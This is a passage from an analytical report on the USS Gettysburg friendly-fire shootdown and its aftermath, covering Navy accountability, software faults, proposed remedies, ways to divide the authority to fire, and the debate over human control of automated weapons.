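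The senior official who defended the certification told reporters that the Navy would still put certified sailors into "challenging situations, as we did with Truman". The same official said 18,000 posts at sea were vacant, according to Breaking Defense, but that total doesn't show whether Gettysburg was short of people because it isn't broken down by ship.

### The cruiser's modernisation

Gettysburg had been out of operation for modernisation from 2015 until it deployed, according to Liberty Nation's *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem*. Five days before the shootdown, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published *Navy Ship Modernization* (2024), which puts the cost of the programme at about $3.7 billion for seven cruisers. Only three, including Gettysburg, will complete the work, and none will gain the five extra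 years of service that the Navy intended. The Navy retired the other four before they could deploy, wasting $1.84 billion.

GAO found weak oversight of the cruiser modernization programme. It reports that Navy leaders discouraged the use of fines, so contractors were not always penalised for poor work. Naval News' *How The U.S. Navy's Cruiser Modernization Failed* quotes GAO's finding that the Navy never wrote an acquisition strategy, an independent cost estimate or a risk management plan for the programme. On five of the ships, including Gettysburg, costs rose 36 per cent above an original estimate of $2.44 billion.

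Changes to the crew probably mattered more on the night of the shootdown. During the long refits, the Navy cut each cruiser's crew from 350 to 45, and Gettysburg's full crew did not return until 12 to 18 months before it deployed, according to WHRO (2025), a public broadcaster in Virginia. That means they returned between March and September 2023. Hodges took command in February 2023, so he had to build a working crew from people mostly new to the ship. The ship had also received the latest version of Aegis, which the crew had to learn, American Homefront Project (2025) reports.

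GAO's findings do not show that bad shipyard work caused the misidentification. In the passage Liberty Nation quotes, the crew's worries before deployment were about spare parts, propulsion and electrical power. The Navy also found the IFF fault on ships that were not cruisers and so were never in the programme. The programme's failure may still have contributed indirectly. Eyer thinks the Navy deployed Gettysburg before the ship was ready because it had too few cruisers, and a successful programme would have given the Navy up to four more.

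### What the Navy has disclosed about discipline

In December 2025 a senior Navy official told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" across "all the operators involved". The Washington Examiner quotes the official as saying that these could range from withdrawing a sailor's watch qualification until they earned it again to "administrative procedures" under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. The official may have meant a commander's power under the code to punish minor offences without a trial, for example with a reprimand or a loss of pay.

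"Operator" would normally mean the sailors at the consoles. It isn't clear whether the word also covered the captain, the battle watch captain who failed to order a cease-fire, or the admiral.

The Navy blacked out names and penalties in all four investigations into the Truman group's mishaps. TWZ points out that Hodges's name does not appear even in the investigation of his own ship. The official told reporters that top commanders had reviewed the penalties and found them appropriate, and added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." The commanders' review explains why the Navy was satisfied, but it hardly justifies withholding the results from everyone else.

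The Navy had a better reason for silence in January 2025, when public comment might have influenced witnesses. Breaking Defense's *Navy's vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025) reports that Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, stressed his commitment that month to preserving the investigations. He still disclosed that Gettysburg had fired on "F/A-18s", in the plural, whereas Central Command's original statement had mentioned only the jet that the ship had destroyed. The investigation was finished by December, so it no longer needed protecting.

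The Navy could disclose whether it disciplined anyone on the admiral's staff without naming people. Sailors may speak more openly to investigators if their names are kept private, which is a fair reason to protect a junior operator but a less persuasive one for withholding whether staff were disciplined.

The aircrews were dissatisfied much earlier. Their accounts of the night leaked onto social media. According to Air Force Times, investigators who looked into the leak concluded that the aircrew were upset because "no action was being taken" to prevent a repetition and because they saw little accountability. Hodges remained in command of Gettysburg for 39 days after the shootdown. It is not publicly known whether the cruiser kept its air defence duties during that time. If it did, pilots were still flying past it on their way back to the carrier, and engineers may not yet have repaired its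 software.

Kirk Lippold, a retired commander who was captain of the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to know the root causes of the group's aircraft losses and who was held responsible for them. He also wanted to know whether a lack of money for maintenance and training had contributed, which disciplining a watch team would not fix.

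### Did the Navy remove Hodges?

Hodges probably left on schedule. Captain John Lucas took over from him in a ceremony at sea on 30 January 2025, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). Hodges had held the post for almost exactly two years, which The Washington Times describes as a standard tour. Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) also reports that he had finished his tour, but calls a ceremony at sea uncommon.

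Much of the confusion comes from the word "relieved", which in the Navy can mean either dismissed or replaced in a routine handover. Air Force Times and TWZ both write that the Navy relieved Hodges, which sounds like a dismissal. But when Lucas left Gettysburg in a routine handover in July 2026, EIN Presswire's *USS Gettysburg (CG-64) Holds Change of Command Ceremony* (2026) also reported that Captain Keith Turner was "relieving" him at an event for friends and family.

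The Navy's notice about Hodges differs from its announcement that Truman's captain, Dave Snowden, had been dismissed. The strike group's commander removed Snowden on 20 February 2025, eight days after the carrier collided with a merchant ship. The official announcement, published in Seapower as *Commanding Officer of USS Harry S. Truman Relieved* (2025), gives the reason as "a loss of confidence in his ability to command". The opening lines of the notice about Hodges contain no such phrase, and Eyer, who does not defend the Navy's conduct, also writes that the Navy did not fire Hodges.

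The on-schedule handover doesn't show whether the Navy punished Hodges or still had confidence in him. The Navy could have disciplined him afterwards without announcing it, and Eyer thought Hodges's career was over in any case. The investigation was still under way in January, and because his tour was about to end, his superiors could replace him without having to decide whether to dismiss him.

### Eyer's objection

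In his article for Station HYPO, Eyer warns that the Navy might blame Hodges to avoid awkward questions about everyone else. He recalls that in the 2000s the staff of the Navy's surface force commander used to call a ship's commanding officer "the sacrificial captain". He argues that once the public has one person to blame, it stops asking questions, and the others who share responsibility can go back to what they were doing before.

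His main example is the software that handled Gettysburg's IFF replies. He says Naval Sea Systems Command delivered it with serious faults and did not disclose them. If the Navy replaces the captain but leaves the software unchanged, the next captain faces the same danger, as does the captain of any other ship that uses it.

Eyer also writes that sailors used to attend long courses on how to fix their systems, but the Navy now expects them to swap parts until something works. If that fails, he writes, they ask for help from ashore, and an expert may take weeks to arrive. His account fits the investigators' finding that the strike group left repeated IFF failures essentially unaddressed, although it's unclear from the finding whether the sailors lacked the skill, the parts or the time.

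He writes that much of the fault lay with Gettysburg, and that a captain bears ultimate responsibility for his ship. But he also infers that responsibility must have spread far beyond the ship, because Hodges was not dismissed. That inference is weak, since Hodges's tour was ending anyway.

The Navy does not appear to have answered Eyer directly. In December 2025, however, its officials confirmed to reporters that Aegis had software faults that put crews at risk in combat, which supports him on one important point. One officer said the Navy had "discovered" that the IFF problem affected more than cruisers, which suggests that it learned this late. Eyer, by contrast, claims that engineers already knew of serious faults when they delivered the program. The officials quoted did not say what Naval Sea Systems Command knew at delivery, information that would settle the matter.

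His prediction of a scapegoat was only partly correct. Investigators criticised the watch team, the admiral and the staff as well as Hodges, and Wikoff criticised himself. But the public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command does not mention that a fault in the ship's equipment played a part.

The investigators' case against Hodges also holds up against most of Eyer's argument. Hodges's sailors could see that IFF replies were failing to appear, so he could have learned that IFF was unreliable and relied on it less without understanding the code. Eyer's objection is stronger for the operator who recognised the jet's radar signals and pressed a button to report it. If nobody had told the crew that such reports could get stuck in the computer, neither the operator nor Hodges had any reason to expect that one would not arrive.

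### Repairs and retraining

Navy officials described several remedies when they released the investigation. TWZ has the figures, and Breaking Defense reports the new office.

| Problem | Announced remedy | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Software faults in Aegis | Over $55 million spent since the shootdown | Which faults, and on which ships |
| IFF fault on several types of ship | A software correction | Whether every ship has it |
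| Poorly prepared watch teams | 15 training initiatives, led by the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center | What they are, and whether crews now perform better |
| Lessons from mishaps going to waste | An Office of Warfighting Advantage, to build them into training | What it has changed so far |

Rear Admiral Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending it to dozens of Navy units and commands so they could change their own practices.

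The $55 million is slightly less than the price of the lost jet, which Business Insider puts at roughly $60 million. It is also about 3 per cent of what the Navy wasted on the four retired cruisers. Even if the figure covers only part of the work, it suggests that money was not the main obstacle to fixing these faults earlier. More probably, nobody had given the faults enough priority, or engineers had not yet seen how they behaved in combat. By then, over 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting, so the Navy had far more data than any test could have provided.

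The Navy may not have finished the IFF correction by December 2025. An officer said it was "on a path to burn down that technical debt", where "technical debt" means faults that engineers have put off fixing. The Navy does not appear to have published a progress report in 2026.

There is little other evidence of whether the remedies work. The Truman group later fought round the clock for 52 days during Operation Rough Rider, and the Navy's investigations of its deployment include no second friendly fire incident. But it isn't known which corrections the ships had received by then, and mistakes of this kind are so rare that 52 days without one would prove little. The announced remedies also do not address the shortage of refuelling ships, which was why the group had trained together for only two days.

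No announced remedy requires a captain to get permission before firing. The Navy could not easily require this in self-defence, because the standing rules of engagement give the right of self-defence to whoever commands the ship. It could more easily change local orders, for instance by requiring an extra check on unknown tracks near a carrier. Those orders are secret, and the blacked-out parts of the investigation may recommend changes to them.

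The software correction could restrict a captain in practice, though. If the corrected software reliably delivers friendly IFF replies to the missile system, the automatic launch block that Eyer describes should work. A captain who mistook a friendly jet for a missile would then still have the authority to order the shot, but the ship wouldn't fire.

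## Would a different division of authority have prevented the shootdown?

A different division of authority could have prevented the shootdown. The least disruptive change would have been a rule requiring Gettysburg's captain to check with the carrier before firing at an unknown track near its landing path. The check would have taken perhaps 15 seconds, but the rule would have worked only if the crew had followed it. Requiring him to ask the admiral before every shot might also have saved the jets, but it could have led to the loss of a ship in a real attack. No public evidence shows how an automatic setting would have treated the jets.

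### Asking the admiral first

The best argument for requiring the carrier's approval before Gettysburg fired is that people on the carrier knew what the jets were. This rule would also have made the staff's slowness less dangerous to the jets. Under command by negation, a ship can fire unless someone objects, so Gettysburg was free to launch both missiles when the battle watch captain gave no order for almost five minutes. If the cruiser had needed his approval, the lack of an order would have prevented both launches.

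But the silence would have lasted just as long if the target had been real. A cruise missile that came over the horizon when the silence began would have reached a ship before the silence was half over.

A staff officer who got the question half a minute earlier might have approved the shot. Air Force Times reported that the staff's screens had shown an enemy cruise missile before the friendly tracks appeared. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen consulted allied staff about an unknown drone and still fired at it, and the drone turned out to be an American Reaper.

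A second supervisor did not prevent an earlier friendly-fire shootdown either. In 1994 two US F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, although the crew of an American radar aircraft was there to control the airspace. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024), published three days after the Gettysburg shootdown, compares the two cases and draws on *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook's book about the helicopters, to argue that such incidents often come from weaknesses in a whole system rather than one person's failing. If so, giving the decision to someone else in the same system may achieve little.

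The rule might not have applied. An admiral cannot take away a captain's right of self-defence, and Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, fired at what his crew had identified as a cruise missile. He could have claimed he had no time to ask.

Giving the cruiser the carrier's information would have been easier than giving the carrier authority over the cruiser's decision to fire. Navies already do something similar in ballistic missile defence. According to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, a higher headquarters tells the ship where to look, but the ship engages the target because communications are too slow for the headquarters to do it accurately. The carrier's landing controllers could likewise have told Gettysburg every few minutes how many jets were still in the air and where. These reports would not have delayed a decision to fire, because they would have arrived before the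 threat did. They would have helped only if someone on the cruiser listened, however, and that night its crew ignored or did not hear several calls to cease fire.

### Giving the decision to the computer

A computer does not tire or expect an attack, which would have been useful on Gettysburg, where investigators suspected fatigue and found that false expectations had contributed to the error.

A Navy crew had misread good data before, in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them. A computer that checked the recorded height would have used better information than the captain received.

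Something similar may have happened on Gettysburg. Ward Carroll's reconstruction, which The New York Sun (2025) published, has the jets flying at 250 knots (about 130 metres per second) and 1,200 feet. They would have been too slow and too high for the hypothetical sea-skimmer rule given earlier, so the computer would not have fired. They would also have been too fast for the drone version of the rule, at least until they slowed down to land.

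Their course would not have protected them, because jets lining up behind the carrier flew almost straight at the cruiser, as a missile would.

Carroll gave his account before the Navy released its investigation, and his figures describe a normal landing pattern, not Gettysburg's radar data. Three things remain unknown:

- whether Gettysburg had any automatic rule active that could launch a missile
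- what speed and height its radar measured once the crew had restored full coverage after the helicopter landing
- whether such a rule would have accepted an operator's "hostile" label without checking the jet's speed and height

If the rule had required only an approaching course and the "Vampire" label that Eyer describes in Station HYPO, the computer would have acted on the operator's mistake, probably sooner than the captain did.

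The strongest objection to automatic fire is that the computer would have received the same faulty identification data as the crew. Speed and height don't always help identify an aircraft either. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both airmen. The Tornado's IFF had not identified it as friendly. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile because of how it was flying, and that the criteria for that classification were too broad.

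A captain can limit this risk by choosing how much autonomy to give Aegis, which has four levels according to the defence website War on the Rocks. Gettysburg's captain could have allowed automatic fire at fast sea-skimmers during an attack and switched it off while jets were landing, but only if he knew they were landing. His watch believed that all the jets were back on the carrier.

The computer could instead have the smaller job of checking for human error. It could warn the captain whenever an operator labelled a track flying at 130 metres per second as a cruise missile, and require a second confirmation before launch. This check would need only an accurate speed measurement from the radar, not IFF or Link 16. It would delay a shot at a real missile only if the radar had measured the missile's speed badly. Whether Aegis already gives such a warning is not public.

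### Letting conditions limit the captain's authority

The captain could also keep the authority to fire but be required to have stronger evidence when his crew is more likely to mistake a friend for an enemy. Navies already vary how much they delegate. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* describes how Australian warfare officers used to gain more freedom as a ship moved from ordinary cruising to action stations. Their freedom now depends mostly on how ready the weapons are and only loosely on the official threat warning.

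These conditions mainly concern the danger from the enemy. The article does not mention the danger of misidentification, which can call for the opposite adjustment. On the night of the shootdown, the Houthi attack was a reason to give Gettysburg's captain wide authority, while the failing IFF and the returning jets were reasons to narrow it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two dangers can vary. During one hour of a raid, eight cruise missiles and four friendly jets approach the ship. During one hour of a recovery, when the carrier's jets are landing, one missile and 20 friendly jets approach. Missiles never answer IFF. Friendly jets go unlabelled 2 per cent of the time when IFF is working and 25 per cent of the time when it is degraded. The chance that an unlabelled track is a missile is the number of missiles divided by the number of unlabelled tracks.

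Suppose also that the crew must spend 15 seconds asking the carrier about each unknown track before firing. Without this check, a crew that detected a cruise missile at 29 km could fire three interceptors in turn. With it, the crew could fire only two, because a third would meet the missile less than 1.5 km from the ship. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of success, 2.7 per cent of missiles would get past three interceptors and 9 per cent would get past two, so the check would raise the share that get through by 6.3 percentage points.

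| Situation | Missiles per hour | Unlabelled friendly jets per hour | Chance that an unknown track is a missile | Extra missiles let through per hour because of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid, IFF working | 8 | 0.08 | 99% | 0.5 |
| Raid, IFF degraded | 8 | 1 | 89% | 0.5 |
| Recovery, IFF working | 1 | 0.4 | 71% | 0.06 |
| Recovery, IFF degraded | 1 | 5 | 17% | 0.06 |

If the crew would otherwise shoot at every unknown track and the carrier always answers correctly, the check saves all the unlabelled jets. In a raid with working IFF, it saves one jet every 12 or 13 hours but lets an extra missile past the interceptors every two hours, which is a bad trade. In a recovery with degraded IFF, it saves five jets an hour and lets an extra missile through about every 16 hours. If a commander considers a missile getting through 50 times as bad as losing a jet, the check is worth making only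 during a recovery with degraded IFF. The ship's guns and decoys might also stop some of the extra missiles.

A track's speed can change the odds further. Suppose that 90 per cent of landing jets appear slower than 300 knots on radar, while measurement errors make only 2 per cent of cruise missiles appear that slow. If an unknown track appears that slow during a recovery with degraded IFF, the chance that it is a missile drops from 17 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent.

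### Tools that already exist

Forces can already narrow a crew's freedom to fire at aircraft through weapons control orders, of which there are three:

- **Weapons free:** fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold,** which the Navy calls weapons safe: fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

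Eyer's description of what escorts must do under air attack closely matches "weapons free". Under "weapons tight", the lack of a friendly label would not have been enough to justify firing. But Gettysburg's crew might have fired anyway, because they thought they had identified a missile and all three weapons-control orders preserve the right of self-defence. "Weapons tight" would have helped only if it had also specified the evidence needed, such as a missile's speed or the signal from its homing radar. A crew that waits for such evidence has less time to shoot down a real missile, and may never get it if the radar's measurements are poor.

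Return corridors, the routes and heights that a return plan sets for friendly aircraft, have drawbacks too. Ships' crews have to be slower to fire inside a corridor, and a Houthi drone could fly into one by chance. Putting the corridor on the side of the carrier away from Yemen would reduce that risk but make the jets fly further. An extra 60 nautical miles at 300 knots takes 12 minutes, which matters to a pilot short of fuel. Commanders also can't freely choose the last part of the route, because a carrier usually turns into the wind to land its jets. Corridors also work only if pilots follow them, and Eyer complains that it is always difficult to get aviators to comply with return procedures.

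The third tool is a required identification step, such as the 15-second call to the carrier. According to Carroll, the first jet was only five miles behind Gettysburg when the cruiser fired. A cruise missile at that distance would be about 33 seconds away, so the call would use up almost half the remaining time. If the target had really been a missile, a crew that first saw it that close would have had a good reason to skip the call. The jet may have appeared on Gettysburg's screens earlier, which would have made the call much easier to require.

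### Would the conditions have applied that night?

A condition can narrow the captain's authority only if someone notices that it applies. Gettysburg's crew thought that IFF was working and that all the jets had landed, so they would have placed themselves in or near the first row of the example, when their real situation was closer to the last.

| Condition for narrower authority | Who knew that it applied | Would it have restricted Gettysburg? |
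|---|---|---|
| IFF or Link 16 is degraded | Some of the crew, but not the new watch in the case of IFF | Only if someone had told the captain or the new watch |
| Friendly aircraft are landing | People on the carrier | Only if the carrier had told the cruiser and the watch had heard |
| The ship has just rejoined the group | The captain and the admiral's staff | Yes |

The last condition would have been the most reliable, because nobody had to detect it in the middle of the night. Gettysburg had arrived on 18 December, and the admiral's staff could have ordered the check with the carrier for the cruiser's first week or two back, or put another ship in charge of air defence. A destroyer may have had less room and fewer people for that job, but it would have supervised the cruiser's shots from outside.

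A rule that automatically narrowed the captain's authority with each equipment fault would have been hard to use. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account of the investigation in which the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. Assuming each repair took an hour, the captain could have had narrower authority for 11 hours a day. Crews might also hide faults if reporting them made it harder to defend the ship, and reports of Gettysburg's faults already weren't reaching the right people.

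The crew might also have ignored a new rule. A Navy officer told TWZ and other outlets that the crew had already skipped steps that would have prevented the shots. If so, adding another step might not have helped. But the check with the carrier has an advantage over the ship's internal procedures, because someone outside the cruiser would expect the call and could notice if it never came.

### The wider argument about human control

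Writers who want people to keep control of weapons and those who want more automation can both find support in the Gettysburg case.

A captain ordered Gettysburg's shots, so the shootdown is better evidence that people can misuse faulty data than that removing them from the decision to fire is dangerous. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) nevertheless cites it as a warning about AI and automated weapons, along with the Patriot accidents of 2003 and a more recent case in Kuwait.

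The case more directly supports a warning from Americans for Responsible Innovation that people who supervise automated weapons end up approving whatever the system proposes, because they trust it too much and have too little time. Breaking Defense reports over-reliance on the ship's technology. This happened even though a person made the final decision, which suggests that requiring human approval doesn't solve the problem by itself.

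The case for more automation is partly moral. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise and tightly limited machine is available shares the blame for harm the machine could have avoided. This fairly challenges the assumption that human decisions are always safer. It would apply to Gettysburg only if an automatic setting would have recognised the jets, and nobody has published the radar data needed to check.

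A third group of writers focuses on when people should decide rather than whether they should. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses proposals in Congress to require human oversight, and where and when human judgement has to occur to be meaningful. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, offers the Pentagon a framework for deciding when, where and how to use autonomous weapons. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes tying the degree of human control to the weapons control terms that forces already use, and trusting commanders to choose the setting. That is close to letting conditions limit a captain's authority, and it has the same weakness, because commanders can choose a suitable setting only if they know the state of their equipment and where their own aircraft are.

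Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing rather than try to override individual shots at the last moment. On Gettysburg, a sailor with only that job might have noticed hours earlier that identification replies from friendly aircraft were disappearing, and warned the captain to trust the system less. The sailor might also have noticed that the cruiser was shooting at several objects spaced evenly along the carrier's landing path, though too late to save the first jet.

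### The shootdown in Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US Air Force F-15Es over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command said the shootdown was a mistake made during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*).

The case resembles Gettysburg's in that defenders under attack mistook several friendly jets for enemies. It is less certain what fired at them. New Lines Magazine wrote within days that most people suspected a Patriot battery, though anonymous officials had blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that experts who studied images of the incident thought a missile from a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. The public still lacks a full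 explanation of the misidentification. If a fighter pilot fired at all three jets, the accident is weak evidence about automatic missile batteries. Whether the pilot had permission in advance or asked a controller first would be more relevant, but neither government appears to have said.
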